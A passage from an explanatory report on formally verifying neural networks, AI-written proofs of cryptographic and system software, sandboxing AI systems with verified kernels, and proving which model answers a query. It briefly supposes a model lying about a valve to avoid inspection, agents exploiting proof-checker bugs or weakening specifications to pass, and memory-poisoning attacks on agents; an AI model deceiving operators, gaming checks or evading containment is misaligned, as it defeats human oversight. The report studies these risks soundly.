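| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
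| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifiers trained for provable robustness | not stated | 6 minutes on average | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every claim about VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, though some of these claims allow changes to only a single pixel. It failed to settle 77 of the 200 claims about vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models. Its attention mechanism multiplies computed quantities together and passes them through functions more complicated than relu, so the bounds loosen sooner. The benchmark's designers had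 already made these transformers shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The transformers were only about 60% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

Training a network to be easier to verify lowers its accuracy. The networks in the fifth row of the table were trained this way. For changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, the better-certified of two CIFAR-10 networks classifies 83.5% of test images correctly and has a proof of robustness for 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks without proofs classify more than 95% of the same images correctly.

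Memory is another limit. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's example, the weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about 4 gigabytes before the verifier has stored any bounds. They split the weights across two processors, which cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks and left the bounds identical. With branch and bound, though, the adjustable slopes that α-CROWN keeps for each neuron take up most of the memory, so splitting the weights does not remove the bottleneck.

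### Trusting the verifier

Verifiers are large programs and have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, but the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. They penalise every tool that reported a proof if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof goes unnoticed when no tool finds one.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the main track. An unfinished tool gave the most, 955, which its author blames on a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Even α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples that are hard to find by standard search.

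On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 claims, while the next best tool reported 123. This could be a breakthrough, but I would not count the 200 proofs until somebody has checked them independently. The benchmark's designers had removed most claims that have counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

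Rounding adds to the uncertainty. Most verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while a deployed network rounds each result, and the order of operations can differ between machines. An input very close to the boundary between safe and unsafe can therefore be a counterexample on one machine but not another. The 2026 rules fix one software version and platform to make the verdicts reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues accept that this does not give a definition of validity that holds on every machine.

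A better remedy would be for each tool to output a proof that a small independent checker could verify, which the organisers call a longer-term goal. Until then, the whole verifier is part of the trusted base. That includes tools like the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck settled 3,108 claims and received no penalties in the main track, which is a good record but has the same limits as any other test record.

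### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing does not analyze the network's internals, so it works on networks too large for bound propagation. However, its guarantee holds only with high probability and applies to a modified classifier.

Start with any classifier f. To classify an input x, make many copies of it, add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to each coordinate, and run f on every copy. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that g returns the same class for every input within a distance

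R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and distance is the square root of the summed squared changes. If only p_A is known, we can set p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

This is because a small change δ in the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. In the worst case, the region where f gives the top class ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. The probability of that class then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ), which stays above one half while |δ| is below R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, R is about 0.58.

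Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They used a lower limit for p_A that had at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too high. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This radius allows a single value to change by half its full range, or all 150,528 values to change by about a third of one step each on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

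More noise increases the radius but makes the images harder to classify. The guarantee also covers only g, so a company relying on it has to deploy g and run the network many times for each decision. Text needs a different kind of randomness, such as deleting or replacing words, because Gaussian noise can't be added to a word.

### Language models

A language model takes as input a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of length ten. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a sound verifier that can only query the model would have to try a number of prompts proportional to this total in the worst case. The argument does not apply to verifiers that read the weights, such as those that use bound propagation, which can cover infinitely many images at once. But these verifiers need a set of prompts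 with structure they can exploit, and "all prompts up to length n" has very little.

TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, is one of the largest language models with any certified property. *BlockCert* (2025) gives certified local Lipschitz bounds for selected parts of it. A Lipschitz bound L means that if the input to a part changes by a distance d, its output changes by at most L × d, and "local" means that this holds only in a limited region. The bounds limit how much each of these parts can amplify a small change, but they don't constrain what the model writes.

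*BlockCert* also proves a theorem about the whole model, and the proof is checked in Lean. The researchers replace each block of the model with an extracted copy and measure the copy's error on a set of prompts. An error in an early block passes through all the later ones, so the theorem multiplies it by their Lipschitz bounds and adds up the results. TinyLlama has 22 blocks. If each could double an error, an error in the first block could grow about two-million-fold by the end. The researchers cannot prove that the blocks do not amplify errors, so they assume it, and they say they offer no formal guarantee for all inputs of a real language model. The checked theorem is again an implication, and most of what it needs to bound the model's error is measured or assumed rather than proved.

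Proofs that cover a whole model from input to output concern much smaller systems or much narrower questions. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works with BERT-tiny, a two-layer model of about 4 million parameters that the researchers use to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They take a finding about the model's internals, such as which word an attention head weights most, and try to prove that it holds for every input in a neighbourhood, not only for the sentence where it was observed. Two attention heads looked the same when the neighbourhood was a plain ball around the input, but the method could tell them apart when it was a set built from paraphrases of the sentence. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, propose formal fairness certificates because replacing a word with a synonym can change a language model's prediction.

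The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to a safety property for a chatbot. One of its two small networks recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. Each test takes the smallest box containing the lists for variants of a sentence with the same meaning, and checks whether the network puts every point in the box in the right class. The two best tools found that it did for 418 of the 1,080 boxes.

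Many points in the box don't correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be something no user could type. Even a successful proof may not cover a real user's question, because the user may phrase it in a way the designers did not generate, which can put it outside the box. The proof also does not verify the language model that produced the numbers, which is by far the larger of the two networks.

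### Shorter proofs from understanding a model

Knowing how a network solves its task may help researchers shorten a proof about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers, then proved lower bounds on each model's accuracy.

Running the model on every input gives its exact accuracy, but with four numbers from 0 to 63 this takes 64^4, or about 16.8 million, runs. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation but is worthless. Proofs between these extremes save computation by using the model's mechanism. These models give most of their attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. For each possible largest number, a proof can bound how much attention the other numbers could draw away and how far they could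 push the output towards a wrong answer. One family of such proofs needs computation that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size rather than its fourth power.

This shortcut makes the bound looser because the proof combines the worst case for attention with the worst case for copying, and perhaps no input produces both. The interval method loosened the bound in the same way in the two-neuron example, by assuming that both neurons could reach 1 together.

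Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and that a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound. They ran into trouble when they simplified further by replacing the model's weight matrices with simple approximations, which left small remainders with no visible pattern. A short proof has to assume that these remainders always combine in the most harmful way, and the assumed errors compound from step to step.

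A follow-up by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), studied networks that combine permutations of five objects, with 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every input and showed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The method is useful for testing an explanation of a network, because an explanation that misses part of the mechanism gives a poor bound. It is still very far from verifying language models. A threefold speedup does not help with 10^47 prompts, and an average accuracy of 95% would still let an attacker look for inputs in the other 5%.

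### Deception and catastrophe

All these methods need a set Y of acceptable outputs, but nobody has an agreed way to write down that set for "the model does not deceive".

Suppose an operator asks a language model at the water company whether the inlet valve is shut, and it answers yes. If the valve is shut, the answer is true. If the valve is open because a sensor has failed, the answer is an honest mistake. If the model has registered that the valve is open and answers yes to avoid an inspection, the answer is a lie. The prompt and the answer can be identical in all three cases, so specifying acceptable outputs for that prompt cannot distinguish them.

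A definition of deception therefore has to refer to something inside the model. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, say that interpretability techniques can sometimes determine what a system assesses to be true, so dishonesty can be defined as stating something the system assesses to be false. Where researchers lack this insight, the paper calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined". Even where a technique works, it usually relies on a detector trained on examples. A proof that the model never contradicts its detector would cover only the detector's output, so the model could still deceive people wherever the detector is wrong.

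Catastrophe raises a different problem from harmful advice, because the harm lies in an output's consequences rather than in its text. The command "open valve 3" is routine in one plant and disastrous in another. Expressing "causes no catastrophe" as a condition on outputs would require a detailed model of the world and a definition of catastrophe within that model.

As a substitute, researchers could train a second network to score outputs for harm and try to prove that the score always stays low. One benchmark in the competition already uses this type of specification. A network generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from each picture. The tools prove that the estimate is close to the requested distance, but not that the picture shows a vehicle at that distance, because the second network may be wrong. For harm, the substitute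 would be weaker still, since people disagree about the correct score and an AI system under optimisation pressure may find outputs that the scorer misjudges.

### The judgement on frontier models

The Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities that grew out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Song and colleagues write there that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions. But they judge that, with current models and methods, quantitative and formal techniques cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, though continued work may help.

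As of late 2026, the best tools can settle most of the claims in a competition built around networks of up to 138 million parameters, but they leave more than a third of the claims about tiny vision transformers open. Researchers have certified how much some components of a billion-parameter language model amplify small changes, but the largest open-weight models passed a trillion parameters in 2025. More memory and tighter bounds would narrow that gap, but they would not supply the missing definition of deception or harm.

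Song and colleagues see nearer-term uses for formal verification in checking the code that AI systems write, the software around a model, and the measures used to contain it. Precise specifications are much easier to write for these.

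## Proving the software that surrounds an AI system

A frontier model depends on a lot of ordinary software. An operating-system kernel divides the machine among programs. A sandbox confines the programs that the model starts, access-control code decides which files and devices they may use, cryptographic code protects their connections, and compilers translate all of this into machine instructions. Engineers can usually write a specification of what each of these should do. For decades, the main obstacle was the labour of proving that the code met its specification. In several 2026 projects, AI systems did most of that labour.

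### What a proof about code establishes

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, a simplified function from ML-KEM. ML-KEM is a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key, and it is meant to resist attack by quantum computers. The function takes a whole number x and should return x mod 3,329, the remainder when x is divided by 3,329. To avoid division, it multiplies x by 1,290,168, drops the last 32 binary digits to get a quotient q, and returns x − 3,329q. The theorem is that if x is less than 2 × 3,329, the function finishes without an error and returns x mod 3,329.

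The theorem would be false without its limit on x. For x = 2,173,836, which is far above the limit, the correct quotient is 652, but the function computes 653 and its result would be −1, which its number type cannot hold. Anyone proving a larger program correct must therefore show that x is within the limit wherever the program calls this function. They can then use the theorem without checking the function's code again. Whole libraries can be verified this way, starting from a few lines of code.

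For a kernel, the specification is usually a simpler, abstract machine, and the proof shows that the code refines it. If B(C) is the set of behaviours of the code and B(A) the set of behaviours that the abstract machine allows, refinement means

B(C) ⊆ B(A).

If no behaviour in B(A) lets a program write to another program's memory, then no behaviour in B(C) does either. Secrecy does not always carry over from A to C. Suppose the abstract machine may return either 0 or 1 in some unused field. Code that always puts one bit of another program's password there still satisfies the formula, because the abstract machine allows both values. To prove that a kernel keeps secrets, researchers have to compare runs that differ only in the secret and show that an observer could not tell them apart.

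### seL4 and CompCert

The best-known verified kernel is seL4. When Klein and colleagues finished the first proof in 2009, the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and the proof had about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The project took about 20 person-years, with 9 spent on reusable tools and libraries and 11 on the kernel itself. If effort grew only in proportion to size, a million lines of code would take more than 1,200 person-years, even without counting the work on tools and libraries.

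CompCert, a compiler for the C language, is the other standard example. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification, because it showed that a realistic optimising compiler could be proved correct. The theorem is again a refinement. If the source program has a defined meaning and CompCert compiles it, the machine code does only what the source program allows.

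Xavier Leroy, who led the CompCert project, reported in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) that the work took 42,000 lines of Rocq (then called Coq) and about three person-years. The compiler's algorithms made up 14% of those lines and the correctness proof 76%, or about five lines of proof for each line of compiler. That ratio is much lower than seL4's, partly because Leroy's team wrote the compiler in the proof assistant's own language, while the seL4 team had to reason about C code that manipulates memory directly.

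Few organisations could afford this kind of work, and each change to the code could break the proof and add to the cost. Language models at first reduced the labour without replacing the expert. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a proof engineer found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed a human "project manager".

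### Microsoft's cryptographic library

Ho and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, verified parts of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library of Windows. Programmers had already ported some of the algorithms from C to Rust. Two tools, Charon and Aeneas, translate the Rust code into Lean functions. AI agents then prove that these functions never crash and that they compute what the published standard requires.

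The agents first help transcribe the standard into Lean, then survey the code, then write a theorem for every function with the proof left blank, and finally fill in the proofs. While working on the proofs, they cannot edit the specification, the axioms or the code without human approval. This restriction matters because weakening the statement being proved is the easiest way to finish a hard proof.

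The sizes of the main components, in lines, show how little of the result a human has to take on trust:

| Component | Text of the standard | Formal specification | Rust code | Proof scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 hash functions | 1,847 | 140 | 1,741 | 10,823 |
| ML-KEM key agreement | 3,628 | 308 | 2,349 | 25,389 |
| AES and AES-GCM encryption | 6,978 | 205 | 3,194 | 21,815 |
| ML-DSA signatures | 4,192 | 500 | 3,352 | 35,006 |
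| All components | 25,729 | 2,827 | 16,680 | 124,777 |

To rely on the ML-KEM proof, a reviewer must read the 308 lines of specification and the theorems about the functions that other programs call. Lean checks the 25,389 lines of proof script, so nobody has to read them. The whole development has 237,160 lines of Lean, about 14 for each line of Rust. That total also includes intermediate statements, tests and 30,253 lines that Aeneas generated. Counting only the proof scripts gives a ratio of 7.5.

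Early in the project, the team needed about six months to verify one layer of ML-KEM. By September 2026, an agent could formalise, write and verify another whole algorithm in about a week, with a few days of human review. Ho and colleagues do not present this speedup as a measure of AI's contribution, because they were improving their other tools at the same time. Five of the eight algorithm families they verified are experimental code that Microsoft does not distribute.

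### Crash freedom for 123 libraries

Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, chose to prove a weaker property about many more programs. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about 123 open-source libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz. This Google project runs fuzz tests, which are short programs that feed a library a huge number of generated inputs and check for crashes.

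Claude turned these tests into specifications. A fuzz test checks that the library survives the inputs it tries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the corresponding theorem concerns whether the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes. The team obtained such theorems for 239 entry points, the places where a test passes its input to a library.

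The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design, and Rocq checks them. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports a total length of 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per entry point on average. Proofs about machine code are long because a single line of C can compile to several instructions, and the proof has to track what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory.

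The work also exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes one in an image decoder that appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. In another, a counter could drop below zero and cause a decompression program to write outside its memory. Claude repaired the bugs it found and proved the repaired versions.

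The theorems behind the "123 verified libraries" cover only single-threaded programs that contain all their library code and use a modelled version of Linux. Most servers and phones have other processor designs and run different machine code, to which the theorems do not directly apply. Crash freedom is also a modest property, since an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would have it.

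### Signal's encryption

AlphaProof Code, which Google DeepMind presented on 10 November 2026, proves a demanding property of compiled code in libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Libnanews' *Signal* lists the properties as confidentiality, authentication, and protection of messages sent before and after certain key thefts. The proof covers the exchange that sets up a conversation and the mechanism that then keeps changing the keys, so that a stolen key exposes only some of the messages.

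The team first had AI agents define in Lean how the processor's instructions, registers and memory work and how Linux runs a program. Humans and agents then wrote the security specifications. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the mathematical reasoning about the protocol took just over 1.2 million lines of Lean, and another 5.3 million connected it to the instructions in the compiled file. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the verification took four weeks and that human experts reviewed every specification. Agents also audited the result and selected 1% of the codebase for people to examine.

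The 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that nobody has proved. That is only 0.4% of the total, but it is more than all the Rust code that Ho and colleagues verified. An error in those 26,000 lines could make the theorem meaningless. The theorem also assumes that the low-level cryptographic operations are correct. Ho and colleagues proved such operations correct in Microsoft's library, but not in Signal's.

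The theorem concerns one library compiled for one type of processor under Linux, so ETV Bharat's headline goes too far in extending the result to WhatsApp, which uses the same protocol. The theorem also doesn't cover the rest of the Signal app. If someone added code to the app that copied each message before encryption, every theorem about libsignal would still be true.

### The trusted base: specifications

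A correct proof can still be worthless if it proves the wrong statement. Suppose an engineer at the water company wants to require the valve to stay shut above 9.8 metres, but types the condition as "whenever the reading is above 9.8 and below 8.9". No reading satisfies that condition, so every program meets the requirement, including one that opens the valve above 9.8 metres and floods the town. A proof assistant will accept the proof. Contradictory axioms are even more dangerous, because anyone can derive any statement from them.

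Reviewers can look for such mistakes in several ways. Ho and colleagues transcribe each standard line by line, so that a reader can compare the two texts, and they run the specification on the standard's official test cases. They also prove facts that should follow from it, such as that decryption reverses encryption. DeepMind's team put two old, already corrected bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and the system proved that both versions were insecure. This test rules out the crudest mistake, an empty specification, which would have accepted the buggy code. But two bugs are too few to show that the specification would expose every flaw that matters.

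Several descriptions of the same system can also become inconsistent. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system for proving which language model produced a reply. The system's developers do not guarantee that their paper, the protocol they formalised in Lean and the running code agree, so someone has to compare them by hand.

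### Models of the machine

A theorem about code needs a description of the machine that runs it. The proof of secrecy for seL4 did not rule out a leak because its description of the machine omitted something. Modern processors have thousands of instructions, and cryptographic code uses some of the less common ones for speed.

Ho and colleagues had to model 133 specialised processor operations. They wrote 122 of them in Rust from the manufacturer's manual, which let them test most of these versions against real processors. They wrote axioms for the other 11. Aeneas cannot translate the code of a function that erases secret data from memory, so they also assumed as an axiom that this function sets every element to zero. If the real function missed some of the data, the proofs would still succeed and a key could remain in memory.

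When many projects share one description of a processor, more people can notice its errors. The Ethereum Foundation bases one of its verification projects on the Sail model of RISC-V, which a group of specialists maintains. The project's list of trusted items also includes the tools that translate the model into Lean. If those tools had a bug, the theorem would be about a slightly different processor.

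### Proof checkers

Lean's kernel is the small program that checks every proof. It is unrelated to an operating-system kernel, but a bug in it can be just as serious. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that a kernel bug in summer 2026 briefly let a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture pass. That unsolved conjecture concerns repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. Mereja gives the episode one sentence and does not describe the bug, so the report is weak evidence for any particular lesson about Lean.

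*Coq Coq Correct!* (Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, 2020) gives better evidence that such bugs recur. It reports that people had found an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, now called Rocq. Most of these probably did no damage, since a human trying to prove a true theorem is unlikely to stumble on an obscure flaw in the checker. An AI agent that makes millions of attempts, and is rewarded in training for any proof the checker accepts, could be much more likely to find one.

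A second, independently written checker is a good defence, because an error would have to get past both programs. A presentation from Lean (2026) describes how disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs. Engineers should also note which shortcuts a proof uses. Some proofs about SymCrypt settle large calculations by running compiled code, which means trusting more software than the kernel alone.

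### Compilers and unverified connections

A proof about source code covers the running program only if the compiler translates the code correctly. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers by generating random programs, compiling each with several compilers and comparing the results. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Some were in the formally verified compiler CompCert, but only in parts that its proof did not cover. After about six years of processor time, they had found no case in which the newest version of CompCert produced wrong code. It was the only compiler they tested for which this was true.

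This is some of the best evidence that verification works in practice. It also shows why the two proofs about machine code are valuable, because they don't require trust in the compiler. Ho and colleagues still have to trust the Rust compiler. In December, Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reported that researchers had found a new bug in that compiler, but did not say that the bug affected SymCrypt.

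Verifying a compiler also requires a precise definition of the language it translates, which may not exist. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes a verified compiler that should eventually translate Solidity, a language for programs that run on a blockchain. It currently translates a simpler language called Yul. The developers have not yet built the part that turns Solidity into Yul, partly because Solidity had no formal definition. They have now written one as a first step and expect it to have gaps.

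Verified code also has to exchange data with unverified code. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer that connects the verified code to the network and disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

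### Hardware and side channels

A program that meets its specification can still leak secrets through the time it takes or the power it draws. For example, a password check that compares one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch gives the right answer for every input, so it satisfies a specification that covers only answers. But a wrong guess takes slightly longer when its first character is right, so an attacker who can time the check can find the password character by character.

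Cryptographic programmers avoid this by writing code whose running time does not depend on the secret. SymCrypt's Rust code follows this style, but Ho and colleagues verify only what it computes, not whether it leaks secrets. SymCrypt's developers check the compiled program for leaks with other tools, which provide less assurance than a proof.

The processor itself may also leak information. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, exploit processors that guess which instructions come next and run them early. A wrong guess doesn't change the program's results, but it leaves traces in the processor's fast memory that another program can detect by timing. Most processor models describe results but not timing, so proofs based on them cannot rule out such attacks.

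A proof also assumes that the machine starts the verified program. Caliptra is a design for the part of a chip that checks its firmware, the built-in software that runs first. One of the flaws Help Net Security reported in December could have allowed Caliptra to run firmware it had not checked. An attacker who controls the firmware might replace a verified kernel before it runs.

### Has specification become the bottleneck?

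Anthropic's researchers argue that verification is becoming practical for ordinary software because proofs no longer take years of expert effort. DeepMind's team had similar success with the proofs but spent most of its own effort on specifications, and concluded that once proofs are easy to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove.

The property each project chose to prove supports both views. A requirement such as "never crashes" applies to almost any program, so Claude could derive it from existing tests 239 times. The published standard for ML-KEM defines exactly what each step must compute. Signal's security goals were harder to express, because the specification has to state what an attacker can do, which keys the attacker may steal and when, and which messages must still remain secret. DeepMind's researchers found that writing such statements against real code also severely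 tested the published literature on the protocol.

Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports the same division of labour. Staff at the cryptography company spent most of their time on statements and definitions, which they reviewed over dozens of iterations. A mathematical theorem may take only a few lines to state, but for a full cryptographic protocol someone may have to audit a thousand lines of Lean. The staff still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

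Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a specification helps. It defines logic bugs as violations of the implicit rules that software should follow. The researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to attempt informal correctness proofs for old versions of four software projects, which contained 21 known logic bugs. The model found 8 of the bugs when it had to work out the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rules.

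AI systems are also getting better at working out the rules. When nine models reviewed the code without being told the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory, since the newer models could recall most of the bugs that were public by 2024. On the nine bugs that no model recognised, these three found 0, 1 and 5, which still suggests real progress.

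Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, tested Claude's specification writing on Clever, a collection of small programming problems. Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems. But each problem comes with a description of the task, and an engineer who starts with a large, old program and a vague idea of what its users need has a harder job.

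Verification is becoming routine where a property is generic or a good standard already exists. Elsewhere, an AI system can draft the specification, but someone who knows what the software is for still has to approve it. Letting the same AI system write the code, the specification and the proof with nobody checking would be risky. If it got the software's purpose wrong, all three could contain the same mistake, and the proof would still succeed.

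### Isolation and access control for AI systems

A proved sandbox is useful for containing AI because the proof does not depend on how the model behaves. The seL4 kernel controls access with capabilities, unforgeable tokens that it stores for each program. A program can use a piece of memory or a device only if it holds the matching capability. Researchers have proved that the kernel enforces these limits whatever instructions the program runs. The proof therefore still holds if the program contains a language model, just as the water tank proof holds for any command from the neural network.

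*PerMIT* (2026) applies this idea to agents that keep notes between sessions. An attacker might plant text in those notes, hoping the agent will later act on it. One theorem, checked in Lean, compares two runs that start from the same approved memory but face different attacks. If the runs also share everything else the theorem requires, they produce the same operations and replies, whatever strategy the agent follows. The proofs cover a single-user system, and the researchers list ten ways their model simplifies the real system. They also had to correct their specification while formalising it.

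None of the three large projects of 2026 verified all the software that runs a frontier model. Such a model typically runs on many graphics processors and serves many users at once, and it depends on Linux and large device drivers. Anthropic's proofs cover only single-threaded programs, and Aeneas does not support concurrency. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers found new bugs in, among other places, the eBPF verifier, which checks extension programs before Linux runs them.

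Engineers have less code to prove if they place a small verified kernel underneath everything else. seL4, one such kernel, can run Linux in one partition, so a model that exploits a flaw in Linux would gain control of that partition but not of the others. This isolation still depends on the hardware that restricts which memory each device can access, and on whoever decides which capabilities each partition receives. If an administrator mistakenly gives the model's partition access to the network, the kernel will allow that access.

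Suppose the water company runs its language model in such a partition. The model can read the tank's records, propose valve commands and write reports for the operators. If the isolation proof's assumptions hold, the model cannot alter the valve code that keeps the tank from overflowing. It can still report that a failing pump is healthy, or keep the tank nearly empty on the day of a fire, because both require only the access it already has. The company could stop the model from proposing commands or writing reports, but then the model would be of little use. To rule out harmful commands while allowing useful ones, the engineers need a specification of how commands affect the tank and the town, which the kernel's specification does not cover.

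## Proving which model is running

The isolation proof for the water company's server holds no matter which model runs inside the partition. Most other evidence about an AI system applies to only one set of weights. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 2,000 questions about pump readings and finds ten false answers. If the provider then serves a different model to the water company, the operators don't know how often that model is wrong.

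*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists substitutions that can save providers money: a smaller model at busy times, weights rounded to fewer digits, skipped layers, a shortened prompt, or a stored answer to an earlier question. An attacker on the server could also alter the weights or the replies. Users can't reliably detect any of these changes from the text they receive.

### From commitment to check

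A cryptographic commitment to a model's weights is a short string that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. The provider can make one with a hash function, which turns any data into a short string and makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same output. The provider cuts the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until one string remains. Changing any weight changes that string. The provider can mix secret random numbers into the hashes to stop people from confirming guesses about a block.

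A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In a proof of inference, the statement is that the weights behind commitment c turn prompt x into reply y. The procedure has five steps:

1. The provider publishes c.
2. An evaluator tests the model, demands a proof with each answer, and publishes the results together with c.
3. A user sends x, and the provider runs the model and returns y.
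4. The provider writes the calculation as equations between whole numbers and produces a proof that they all hold.
5. The user runs a verifier on c, x, y and the proof.

Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the user has to get the commitment c from the evaluator or someone else they trust. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could supply the commitment to its cheap model, and every proof would succeed.

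Checking a proof takes far less work than running the model, which is mostly matrix multiplication. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = M for n × n matrices. Recomputing the product in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Mr, which takes 3n². If M is wrong, at least one row of AB − M is not all zeros. When the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, that row times r equals zero for only one in p choices of r. With a 64-bit prime, a false claim passes the check about once in 10^19 attempts.

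A user who isn't allowed to see the weights can't do this comparison directly, so the provider also commits to the intermediate values. It first encodes them so that changing any value alters a large share of the encoded data, which means the verifier needs to check only a few random positions. A hash of everything the provider has committed to determines the random choices, so the provider can't learn them in advance and choose false values to match.

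All of this requires a calculation with exactly one right answer. Language models usually run on rounded, floating-point numbers, so their results can depend on the order of operations. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that this order varies with the software and the number of requests the chip handles together. If a different order changes one token, every later token can change too. Proof systems such as Solberg's avoid the problem by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

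Solberg's integer version is a slightly different model from the 16-bit original. In a test on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the two versions produced the same next token at 86.3% of positions, and the integer version scored 1.4 percentage points lower on a standard knowledge test. An evaluator therefore has to test the integer version, because the commitment identifies that one.

### FlashProve

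Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and released it as open source on 2 November 2026. They tested it on a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with 4-bit weights. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. Help Net Security gives these results for one H100 graphics processor (GPU) with 24 processor cores:

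| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens per second |
| Proof size for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking time | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| One-off commitment to the weights | 39 minutes, for roughly 16 million requests |
| Commitment file for the user | 6.5 MB |
| Overhead per GPU against ordinary serving | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

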